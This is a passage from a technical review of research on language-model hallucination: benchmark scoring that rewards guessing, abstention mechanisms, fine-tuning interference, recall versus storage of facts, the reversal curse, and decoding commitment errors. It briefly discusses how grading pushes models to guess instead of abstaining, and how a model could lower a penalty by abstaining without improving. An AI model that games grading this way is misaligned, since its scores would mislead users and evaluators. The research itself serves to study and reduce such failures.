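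The comparison shows that the less reliable model can score higher on accuracy. It doesn't show that leaderboards caused o4-mini to guess, because the two models differ in many other ways and OpenAI hasn't published the rewards it used in training. The newer model abstained far more often while most popular tests still gave no credit for abstaining, so developers can evidently reduce guessing before the leaderboards change, even if the leaderboards discourage it.

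### Scoring with a stated threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the tests by stating a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t). If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, for example, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives 2 here, which is a slip; the 2026 version has 3.)

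| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Expected score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and the American SAT once used them. The new elements are telling the model the penalty and adding it to the main benchmarks instead of creating more special tests for hallucination. When the instructions state the penalty, a model doesn't have to infer how cautious to be, and it can guess on one question and abstain on another. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring on SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini, so it had evidently been abstaining on some questions it could answer correctly.

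Kalai and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. All four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. The models were overconfident about when to answer, even when they were told the penalty.

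The same experiment tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Without a stated rubric, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared about accuracy would reject it. With a stated rubric, the safeguard improved the score at every error penalty tested. When the penalty was zero, though, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so that result provides little evidence about abstention.

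### How a model may decide whether to answer

The argument about incentives addresses which behaviour training favours, but not how a model arrives at an answer or an abstention. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a more readable copy of the model by replacing the neurons in its MLPs with 30 million features, each of which tends to become active for a recognisable concept. They traced how the features influenced one another, then tested their findings by changing those features in the original model. For example, Claude correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, it answered "Sacramento".

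*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* found that the model it studied declines to answer by default. The features that lead it to decline are active unless other features, such as those for familiar names, suppress them. A question about Michael Jordan activates the familiar-name features, so the model answers. According to the paper, this can misfire for a name like Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The name is familiar enough to suppress the default, but the model may not know the particular fact the user asked for, and then it makes one up.

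Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their cases as proof that such mechanisms exist, but don't claim that the mechanisms are general. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) report related evidence from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, which has internal signals for whether it recognises an athlete or a film. A later analysis, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, found that manipulating these signals still worked on an Arabic prompt for which the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, so recognising a name is evidently separate from having the right fact about it.

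Language models differ greatly in how readily they abstain by default. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 made-up names of bacterial species and allowed them to reply "NA" if they didn't know a species. A model hallucinated if it instead assigned the species to a category, known as a knowledge group. Llama-3.2-3B did so for 92% of the nonexistent species, GPT-5 for 2.5% and GPT-5-nano for 0.5%. Every name was invented, though, so a model that always replied "NA" would have a perfect score.

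In ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found a different order of events. Just before the commitment step, they compared the highest logit among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure", with the highest logit among all other tokens:

margin = highest answering logit − highest abstaining logit

The sign of this margin matched what the models did in 97.6% of cases. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, but it still favoured answering 27% of them. Among the attention heads (the separate units that make up attention) and MLPs with the most influence on the margin, those that favoured answering were mostly in earlier layers. Those that favoured abstaining were mostly in the last fifth of the network, and their effect was often too weak to reverse the outcome.

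Amplifying the late components that favour abstaining reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%. It also raised the share of answerable questions they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%, so the change mostly made the models more cautious overall. Removing the components labelled as favouring answers mainly turned abstentions into answers, the opposite of the expected effect. Those components also seem to help the models distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

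Claude 3.5 Haiku, then, tends to decline unless recognition overrides that tendency, whereas these smaller models tend to answer and have to override that to abstain. The findings may not conflict, because the models were trained differently and Nguyen and colleagues mostly used questions that familiarity with a name doesn't settle, such as questions about a passage that lacks the answer. Their study also leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, so it doesn't show that the same mechanism operates when a model has the fact.

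### New facts that disturb old ones

Training can also make a model give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly. In 2024 Zorik Gekhman and colleagues reported that this happens when fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) uses facts the model didn't know. Hallucinations fell at first and later rose. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment and investigated the cause.

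Both studies sorted facts by asking the model about each one with several differently worded prompts. A fact was "highly known" if the model always answered correctly and "unknown" if it never did. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned models on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested them on other highly known facts held out of training. Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model, first learned the question format and reached 93% on the held-out facts. Its accuracy then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed near 96%, so the unknown facts caused the drop.

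Fine-tuning may teach the model to guess, because it rewards an answer to every question, including those the model can't answer from its own knowledge. If so, training on any set of unknown facts should do similar harm. Another possibility is that the model runs out of room to store new facts, in which case the harm should grow with the number of new facts. A third is interference, in which learning about one thing changes how the model represents similar things.

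Researchers tested these explanations by teaching a model different numbers of made-up facts about places. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, and others had random labels, such as Loc_fcfb42. After learning facts about realistic names, such as that Bergadena is in Greece, the model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. With random labels, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. This is strong evidence for interference, because a habit of guessing or a lack of room would not explain why the names mattered so much.

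The loss is also largely avoidable. When the researchers penalised the model for drifting from its own earlier predictions, a technique called self-distillation, it learned the new facts almost as well and lost only about 2 points on the held-out ones. On Alpaca, a more realistic set of instructions and replies, ordinary fine-tuning left accuracy on known facts 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below its starting level, so the effect in practice may be modest. These experiments used small models without reasoning. They also measured only answers, so a lost answer could mean that the weights no longer held the fact or that the model could no longer recall it.

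### How far the account reaches

Kalai and colleagues claim that their analysis applies widely. The basic theorem doesn't depend on next-word prediction or a particular kind of network, and E can be any set of errors. The argument about grading also covers models that search the web or reason before answering, since grading still rewards a guess when the search or reasoning fails. They also include errors about information in the prompt. For example, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and got it right. They classify the miscount as a "poor model" error, meaning that the model represents the task badly. The theorem covers these errors as well as those caused by missing facts.

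The theorem also applies to facts the model has stored, but it explains less about them. For birthdays, it comes with a reason for the errors and an estimate of how many to expect. For a stored fact, it implies only that a model which misjudges texts about the fact will also generate false ones. It doesn't explain why the model misjudges them. The number of facts seen once is used to estimate how much is missing from the training data, so it can't explain the failures of recall that Calderon and colleagues measured, since GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored nearly all the facts in question.

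Incentives explain more about why the model gave a false answer instead of abstaining. Under ordinary grading, a model that can't recall a stored fact does best by guessing, much as a model that never learned it does. The familiar-name mechanism could make guessing more likely, since a model probably recognises the names it has stored facts about. Reversed questions could test this mechanism. If recognising the name controls abstention, models should decline to answer more often when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk than when asked where Oasis played their first gig.

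The account is weakest when a model is confident and wrong, which can happen even when it has the right information. Suppose a picture clearly shows an animal with an extra leg, but a model is 95% sure that the animal has the usual number. With a threshold of 90%, the expected score for answering at that confidence is still half a point higher than for abstaining. If the model is right about such pictures only half the time, it loses an average of 4 points per question. Training on this score would eventually penalise the overconfidence, but the model could reduce the penalty by learning to abstain on such pictures without getting any better at counting legs.

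## Stored facts that a question fails to recall

Calderon and colleagues argue that the strongest language models now get facts wrong mainly because they can't recall what they have stored, not because they never learned it. They call missing facts "empty shelves" and stored facts that a model can't reach "lost keys". A larger model or more training data can supply missing facts, but a model that already holds a fact needs better access to it, perhaps through further training or thinking before it answers. Developers can't tell from an ordinary test which remedy they need, because a wrong answer looks the same in both cases.

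### Testing each fact ten ways

To separate the two problems, the researchers built a test called WikiProfile from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, which most models have probably seen in training. They started with 10,000 pages and had Gemini-2.5-Pro select facts, write questions about them and check the questions with Google Search. They dropped a fact if any question about it was ambiguous or had several right answers. After a final check by hand, 2,150 facts remained.

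Each fact has ten questions. One fact, for example, is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of the group Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. Two questions test encoding by having the model complete the Wikipedia passage, which stops just before Paterson's name, or answer a question about it. Four test recall without the passage. Two are direct and ask for the bassist, and two are reversed and ask for the band. The last four test recognition with multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

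Thirteen models answered every question eight times with thinking and eight times without, producing about 4.5 million responses. Gemini-2.5-Pro graded them. The grade for a question q is the share of right answers among those that were clearly right or wrong:

g(q) = right / (right + wrong)

A model encodes a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of the two passage tasks, and knows the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for all four recall questions. Calderon and colleagues chose different standards because they think one success with the original context is enough to show that the weights hold a fact, but a model that knows the fact should be able to answer however the question is put. They measured encoding with thinking switched off so that the model couldn't work out the missing name from other facts.

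These definitions give each fact one of five profiles:

| Profile | What it would mean for the Oasis fact |
|---|---|
| Encoding failure | The model can't name the Boardwalk even with the passage, and thinking doesn't help it answer the questions |
| Recall failure | The model completes the passage but fails at least one recall question, even with thinking |
| Recall with thinking | The model completes the passage but needs to think to answer all four questions |
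| Direct recall | The model completes the passage and answers all four questions without thinking |
| Inference without encoding | The model can't complete the passage but works out the answers, for instance from knowing that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a club there |

### What the models stored and what they recalled

The strongest models had stored nearly every fact, but when they answered without thinking, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Thinking reduced these failures to 11% of facts for Gemini-3-Pro and 12% for GPT-5.

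| Profile (share of facts) | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma3-27B | Gemma3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | 1.6% | 4.0% | 6.8% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
| Recall failure | 10.9% | 12.2% | 17.6% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Recall with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 17.9% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Direct recall | 72.2% | 61.6% | 56.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Inference without encoding | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

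Among the facts that Gemini-3-Pro didn't know even with thinking, 87% were recall failures. For GPT-5.2 the figure was 72%.

In Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut encoding failures from 85% to 23% but raised recall failures from 13% to 32%. Recall failures became more common because there were many more stored facts to recall. The smallest model stored 14.3% of the facts and directly recalled 0.9%, or about 6% of what it had stored. The largest stored 76.4% and directly recalled 36.2%, or about 47% of what it had stored. These figures, from Calderon and colleagues, suggest that larger models get better at recalling what they store, although the paper concludes that they don't necessarily do so.

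Recall was especially poor for rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. But it directly recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

Reversed questions were harder too. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had stored, and both reversed questions for 74%. All the other models except Gemini-2.5-Flash showed the same pattern. In multiple choice, however, nine models did better on the reversed questions and the other four did about equally well on both. Changing the wording while keeping the direction had no significant effect on average performance in any of 104 comparisons.

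### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) made the difficulty with reversed questions well known in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about invented people, such as that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always with the name and description in the same order. The largest GPT-3 model could name a person from a description 96.7% of the time if the description had come first in training, but never if the name had come first.

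The model gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the same training set. Larger models, more data and extra examples of other facts in both orders didn't help. But a model can easily reverse a fact that is in its prompt, so the failure lies in what it learns from training text, not in an inability to treat the fact and its reversal as equivalent.

Berglund and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Training on "A is B" adjusts the model's weights so that A better predicts B. This may add information about B to the model's representation of A, much as the hidden state for "Beats Music" comes to contain "Apple". The adjustment does not reward adding information about A to the representation of B.

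They also tested GPT-4 on 1,000 real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, giving 1,573 parent-child pairs. Given the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded for only 33% of those pairs, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as success. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but couldn't name Tom Cruise when asked for her son. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, because the researchers couldn't see how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4's training may also have led it to avoid some questions about private individuals, although Llama-1 models without such training showed the same asymmetry.

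Other researchers then found that the training method matters. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which was trained to fill in blanks as well as to continue text, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both normal and reversed word order, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversed questions.

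These results suggest that the reversal curse is a storage problem, in which the model never forms the link from B to A. Calderon and colleagues argue instead that the model stores the link in both directions but fails to recall it in one. Their evidence is that models can pick the right answer to a reversed question from a list.

A multiple-choice question puts the answer in the prompt. If a model is asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk and "Oasis" is one of the options, it can start from "Oasis" and recall the Boardwalk, which is the direction it learned, so it doesn't need a link from the Boardwalk to Oasis. One test would be to give multiple-choice questions to models trained on Berglund and colleagues' invented facts. If the models chose the right name even though they gave it no extra probability in an open question, recognition would be compatible with a one-way link.

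Real facts also differ from the invented ones in that most of them probably appear in both orders somewhere in the training data. GPT-5 scored 74% on reversed questions, while GPT-3 failed nearly all of them, but the two studies may be measuring different things. Even a model that stores only the forward link has enough information to answer a reversed question if it can generate the right candidate.

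### Text that a model can recite but not use

A model may fail to recall a fact even when the question follows the direction of the training text. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) demonstrated this with six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. The researchers trained small models on only these biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions about half the people. They tested the models on questions about the other half, which the models could answer only by drawing on the biographies.

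When each person had a single biography with the sentences in a fixed order, the models memorised the text but could score as low as 0% on the questions, however they were fine-tuned. Accuracy improved greatly when the training data included several versions of each biography, with different wording or the sentences shuffled. Adding versions of only some people's biographies also helped the models recall facts about the others.

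Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. In the models trained on varied biographies, they could read a person's attributes from the hidden state at the name. In the other models, the information was spread over the rest of the biography. If the employer always follows the same four sentences, a model can predict it from all of that text together without attaching it to the person's name. But a question about the employer supplies only the name. This fits the three-stage account of recall by Geva and colleagues, in which the model extracts the answer from the associations it has added to the subject's representation.

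A model that can finish a Wikipedia passage may have memorised the words without connecting the fact to its subject. This would count as a recall failure in WikiProfile, but the cause is how training stored the fact, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that later fine-tuning couldn't repair it. They recommend rewording important texts in several ways before pretraining and including questions early in training. When they mixed questions about half the people into the original training, models answered 86.6% of questions about the other half correctly, even with only one biography per person. But their models were tiny and their biographies far more uniform than the web, so we can't tell from this result how often large models store facts without connecting them to their subjects. Rewording also has limits, since the reversal curse remained when Berglund and colleagues used 30 wordings of each fact.

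### Why thinking helps with one-step facts

The models trained to think recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall without thinking. Thinking helped even though a question such as where Oasis played its first gig can't be broken into steps the way a hard problem can. The gains were largest where recall without thinking was weakest. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which narrowed the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

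Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right by chance. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it might help the model find the fact itself.

More varied answers could turn a model that is wrong eight times out of eight into one that is right twice, but not into one that is right nearly every time. In the Gemini and GPT-5 models, thinking improved both the chance of at least one right answer and the chance of being right consistently, so variety can't be the whole explanation. Gemma 3, which had no special training in thinking and reasoned step by step only because it was prompted to, became more likely to get at least one answer right but less consistent. The gain in consistency may therefore depend on training models to think, though these families also differ in other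 ways.

It is harder to rule out that a model infers the answer while thinking instead of recalling it. The researchers' main evidence against this is that thinking recovered only 5–20% of the facts a model hadn't stored, a much smaller share than it recovered of stored facts. But they acknowledge that a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it. The comparison also rests on few cases for the strongest models, since Gemini-3-Pro had failed to store only about 40 of the facts.

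*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) investigated how thinking helps models recall facts. The researchers used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which uses templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?". Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B answered each question 100 times with thinking and 100 times without. Thinking increased the share of questions that a model answered correctly at least once, and the improvement was often greater with many attempts than with one. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions involve a single step, and the researchers found no evidence that thinking helped more on the more complex ones.

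#### Extra computation

One possible mechanism is extra computation. Every token in the model's thinking has its own hidden states, and attention can draw on all of them when the model answers. The model could use these states for processing unrelated to the tokens' meaning.

To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original, then had the model answer. The table shows how often a single answer was right. (The last row leaves out 2.5% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions and 3.9% of the EntityQuestions ones, so small differences between it and the other rows mean little.)

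| Gemini-2.5-Flash | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Thinking replaced by filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |

Some of this improvement could come from the thinking mode itself, if training made the model better at answering in that mode. To check this, the researchers also tried a single "Let me think." in the same mode. The longer filler worked consistently better, which is good evidence that the additional computation helps. On SimpleQA-Verified, however, the benefit grew only until the input was about 2,000 tokens long, then shrank.

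#### Related facts

The other mechanism is priming, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to find. Gemini-2.5-Flash named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal when thinking was switched off, but with thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then extracted the facts from the model's thinking, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest in the prompt with thinking switched off. The model again answered Birendra, but it named the seventh king when they supplied meaningless text of the same length instead.

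The same procedure worked on both sets of questions. The lists of facts helped considerably more than filler of equal length and recovered most of the benefit of thinking when the model had many attempts. A list could still mention the answer as long as it didn't connect it to the question, so the model might have simply copied a name. When the researchers removed every fact that contained the answer, the benefit was smaller but still clearly greater than that of filler.

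Priming may not be the best description of every case. A list of the first nine kings of Nepal can bring up related names, but it also lets the model rule out candidates. The researchers note that models often list candidate answers while thinking, which could explain why thinking is so useful for reversed questions. A model that can't recall Oasis when asked about the Boardwalk could list Manchester bands and then recall where each one first played.

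It is also unclear how much each mechanism contributes. Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to related facts, and their results with many attempts support this. But with a single attempt, the table shows that filler did almost as well as ordinary thinking. Related facts may matter most for answers that the model would otherwise almost never produce. All these experiments on mechanisms used one model, Gemini-2.5-Flash.

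A model that recalls facts on the way to an answer may make some of them up. The researchers checked the facts in the model's thinking with a version of Gemini that could search the web. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts were correct and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Much of this difference arises because harder questions lead to more errors in both the thinking and the answer. A smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. They didn't test the effect of inserting false facts, so the false facts may be a sign that recall was already going badly rather than the cause of the wrong answer.

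### How much of the gap comes from the test

WikiProfile may overstate how much a model has stored. Its passages average around 100 words, and a model could use them to guess a name it doesn't remember. The researchers tried to prevent this by having Gemini-2.5-Pro reject names that were easy to guess. For instance, its instructions warned against asking for the country in a sentence that says an airline is based in Johannesburg. Gemma3-1B completed only 14% of the facts, which suggests that the passages don't give most answers away. But larger models are better at guessing, in addition to knowing more. Running the same tasks on facts that became true after a model's training ended would show how often it can guess correctly.

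The unequal standards for encoding and knowing also widen the gap. Suppose a model has a 92% chance of passing any of the questions, with or without the passage, and that each result is independent of the others. Then

P(passes at least one of two) = 1 − 0.08² = 99.4%

P(passes all four) = 0.92⁴ = 71.6%

Gemini-3-Pro's actual figures are 98.1% and 72.4%. A model that gained nothing from the passage could therefore produce almost the same gap. The calculation exaggerates the effect, because a model that fails one question about an obscure fact is likely to fail the others too. Still, the size of the gap is poor evidence that restoring the context makes recall easier. Comparing one passage task with one direct question would be fairer.

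The same problem affects the finding on rare facts. If a model passed 93% of questions about popular facts and 77% of questions about rare ones, the encoding rates would be 99.5% and 94.7%, about 5 points apart, while the recall rates would be about 40 points apart. These standards would produce a larger gap in recall than in encoding even if rare facts were equally harder on every task.

Calderon and colleagues ran several checks, though none removes the difference between needing one success and needing four. When they raised the passing grade from 0.5 to 0.99, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, so a few lucky responses don't explain their success with the passages. Treating partial answers differently barely changed the results, and a grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the original one on 98.2% of a sample. Reversed questions also remained harder when the researchers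 included facts the models hadn't stored and when they compared answers of the same type, such as people or places.

Comparisons that apply the same standard to both sides avoid this problem. Direct and reversed recall each require two successes, so the 9-point difference for GPT-5 is not a product of the scoring. Nor is the benefit of thinking, because the questions and the standard stay the same. Gemini-3-Pro came to know 14.9% of the facts only when it could think, and GPT-5 21.5%. They answered all four questions about each of these facts without seeing the Wikipedia passage, so their weights must have held enough information to produce the answers, whether by recall or by inference. (The net gain is slightly smaller, since thinking also made the models lose some facts.)

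This is the strongest evidence that recall limits accuracy. The evidence is weaker for the 11–12% of facts that the two models failed to recall even with thinking, because only the passage tasks indicate that the models had stored them. On those tasks, the models may have guessed some answers correctly and produced others from memorised wording of the kind that Allen-Zhu and Li found.

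## Correct answers that lose to another word

A model may also recall the right answer and still output a different one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a correct token in second place loses even if it trails by a tiny amount. Some researchers argue that a large share of false answers arise this way, when the model commits to an answer. If they are right, a different choice at that step could avoid these errors without the model learning anything new.

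The claim that a model held the correct answer but gave another is hard to test, because a model gives nearly every token some probability. When the correct token ranks second, the model may have had the answer and still output the wrong one, or it may have been uncertain and guessed wrong.

### Correct answers that fade in the later layers

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, proposed an early form of the idea. They gave models worked examples with wrong labels, followed by a new item to classify. In a toy version of the task, the examples labelled vegetables as "sport" and the new item was "beet". The researchers used the logit lens to read the model's prediction at each layer. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples had right or wrong labels. In the later layers, accuracy kept rising with right labels but fell with wrong ones.

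When the researchers switched off everything after layer 16 of 28 in GPT-J, its average accuracy with wrongly labeled examples rose from 37.4% to 47.7%, while its accuracy with correctly labeled ones fell only from 65.5% to 64.0%. Switching off just the late attention heads, some of which were copying labels from the examples, worked almost as well. The gain was only about 3 points for GPT2-XL and 1 point for GPT-NeoX. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) also found, on most of its datasets, that stopping at an earlier layer helps when the prompt is misleading.

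A prompt full of wrong labels encourages the model to continue the pattern, so these results don't show that models discard right answers to ordinary questions. *CoRect* (2026), a paper on conflicts between supplied text and stored knowledge, found that the correct token ranked first at some layer but wasn't the final output in 282 of 500 cases. In 128 of those cases, the token stayed first until the last layer. The count would be more informative if we knew how often wrong tokens also ranked first at some layer but weren't the final output.

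*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that when models count letters, their last layers also lower the probability of the correct count. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer's attention heads removed about 9% of probability mass from the correct count, and the final MLP removed another 8%.

For arithmetic, by contrast, *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that the result of a large addition appeared only around layers 35 to 40 of a model whose final layer was the 44th, and that its probability rose sharply in that final layer. Stopping this model early would remove the right answer, so late layers don't generally spoil answers that earlier layers got right.

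### The selection margin

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each model 500 factual questions, such as where a person was born, from PopQA, which covers facts of varying popularity. They put three solved examples before each question so that the models would begin directly with the answer.

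They define the selection margin as the logit of the correct answer's first token minus the logit of its strongest rival:

M = z(correct) − z(strongest rival)

The margin is the correct token's logit minus the logit of the highest-scoring other token, counting only tokens that contain a letter or digit. If those logits are 14 and 15, the margin is −1 and the other token is about 2.7 times as probable. A model failed a question if the margin was negative, or if the two tokens tied and the other one ranked first. The models failed on 358 to 426 of the 500 questions.

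Ruscio and Thompson tested whether the correct token was decodable in these failures by applying three methods, which they call readers, to hidden states from the middle layers. The readers are the logit lens, a trained probe, and a tuned reader, which converts a middle-layer state into the form of a final-layer state before applying the output matrix. A failure counts as readable if the correct token scores higher than up to eight decoys, which are answers to other questions of the same kind, such as other people's birthplaces. As a control, the researchers trained an identical probe with a randomly chosen candidate marked as correct.

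| Reader | Readable failures (range across eight models) |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23–42% |
| Tuned reader | 33–43% |
| Trained probe | 27–31% |
| Control probe with random labels | 10–15% |
| All three readers agree | 10–16% |

The control scored close to chance, since a random ordering would rank the correct token above all eight decoys 11% of the time. The trained probe exceeded the control by 14 to 21 points in every model, so some failures contain information about the correct answer. But the readers often identified different failures as containing it.

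A readable token may also reflect partial knowledge. A model that knows only that a writer was French will probably score "Paris" above "Tokyo" and "Lima" as her birthplace. These decoys rule out a reader that detects only that the answer is a city, but they don't test whether the model can tell the right city from other French cities.

Common words have an advantage in this competition. Ruscio and Thompson averaged the final hidden states over all the questions and calculated the logits that this average state would produce. These logits were higher for more frequent tokens, and in 67–82% of failures they were higher for the winning rival than for the correct token. Yet removing the direction associated with frequency from the hidden state put the correct token first in only 1.7–5.4% of failures, compared with 0.5–2.1% for a random change of the same size. Frequency can therefore decide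 the outcome when two tokens are close, but it doesn't explain most of these errors.

### Raising the correct token's score

Ruscio and Thompson then edited the final hidden state to see what it would take for the correct token to win. Let h be that state, and let u be the direction of the correct token's row in the output matrix, scaled to length 1. The answer support is π = h · u, which measures how far the state points toward the correct token. The edit raises the support to T, its median value in the questions the model answered correctly:

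h′ = h + (T − π)u

This put the correct token first in 83–92% of failures, compared with at most 0.6% for a random change of the same size. Lowering the rival's support to a typical level succeeded in less than 8% of cases. In five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, raising the answer support succeeded less often, from 47% in the smallest to 85% in the largest. (The corrected version of the paper replaces an earlier one that normalised the final hidden state twice, which distorted its measurements.)

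The edit that recovers 83–92% of failures requires the researchers to know the correct token in advance, and it pushes the state straight toward that token. The same push toward a wrong city might make that city win just as often, so the recovery rate alone doesn't show that the models almost had the answer. The random control doesn't test this, because a random direction favours no particular answer. A better control would raise a decoy's support to the level T. If the decoy then won about as often, the recovery rate would be evidence of how the output matrix works, not of what information the model held. Ruscio and Thompson claim only that enough answer support makes the correct token win, whatever caused the original error.

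Ruscio and Thompson used the logit lens as the reader and paired each readable failure with an unreadable one that had a similar margin. In all eight models the readable failure was less likely to recover, by 7 to 16 points, although in three of the models the difference could be due to chance. This is another reason to doubt that the readers had found answers the model nearly gave, because such failures should be the easiest to repair. The cause of the difference is uncertain. In the Qwen3 models, the correct token had more support in readable failures than in unreadable ones with similar margins, which suggests that the competing token may have had more support too. Raising the correct token to a fixed level would then be less likely to put it ahead.

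Getting the first token right still left most answers wrong. When the researchers made the edit during generation and let the model continue, 30–38% of the full answers were correct. Some of the recovered tokens also began other names. Even 30–38% may overstate what the models knew, because the first token is a strong hint, and when the whole answer is a single token, the edit supplies all of it.

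The paper's best evidence that a model had the answer comes from changes in formatting. Ruscio and Thompson asked each of 500 questions in four formats, for example with "Q:" and "A:" in place of "Question:" and "Answer:". For 18 to 45 of the questions, depending on the model, the model answered correctly in one format but not in another, so it could evidently produce those answers. The researchers copied the hidden state at the last position from the successful run into the failing one, three-quarters of the way through the network, and let the remaining layers run. This edit, which didn't require knowing the correct token's direction, made the correct token the top prediction in 56–89% of the failing runs, compared with 0–12% when the copied state came from a different question.

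If copying the state that enters the last quarter of the network usually repairs the answer, the important difference between the two runs must usually exist by then, before the wrong token wins at the output. This makes these errors harder to distinguish from failures of recall, because in the three-stage account by Geva and colleagues, a weak or incomplete extraction would also leave the correct token with too little support. These errors are fairly rare, at 4–9% of the questions, although other changes of wording might reveal more.

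Accepting only one token as correct also creates some false failures. Llama-3.1-8B began with the expected token on 28.4% of questions, but with the first token of some accepted answer on 33.2%. The additional 4.8% of questions counted as failures, although the model may have used another name for the right answer.

### One answer with several first tokens

An answer with several names, or surface forms, can lose because the model splits probability among them. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in multiple-choice tests that score each option by its probability. If a model splits probability between "computer" and "PC" but only "computer" is an option, that option's score leaves out the probability given to "PC".

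Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, apply this idea to the commitment step. For an answer c, they collect the first tokens of all its accepted names into a set S and add up their probabilities:

P_mass(c) = Σ P(v | question), summed over every token v in S

In their main example, the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gives these probabilities to the first token:

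| First token | Probability | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Mos | 0.312 | Wrong answer |
| Saint | 0.244 | Correct answer |
| C | 0.131 | Correct answer |
| St | 0.115 | Correct answer |

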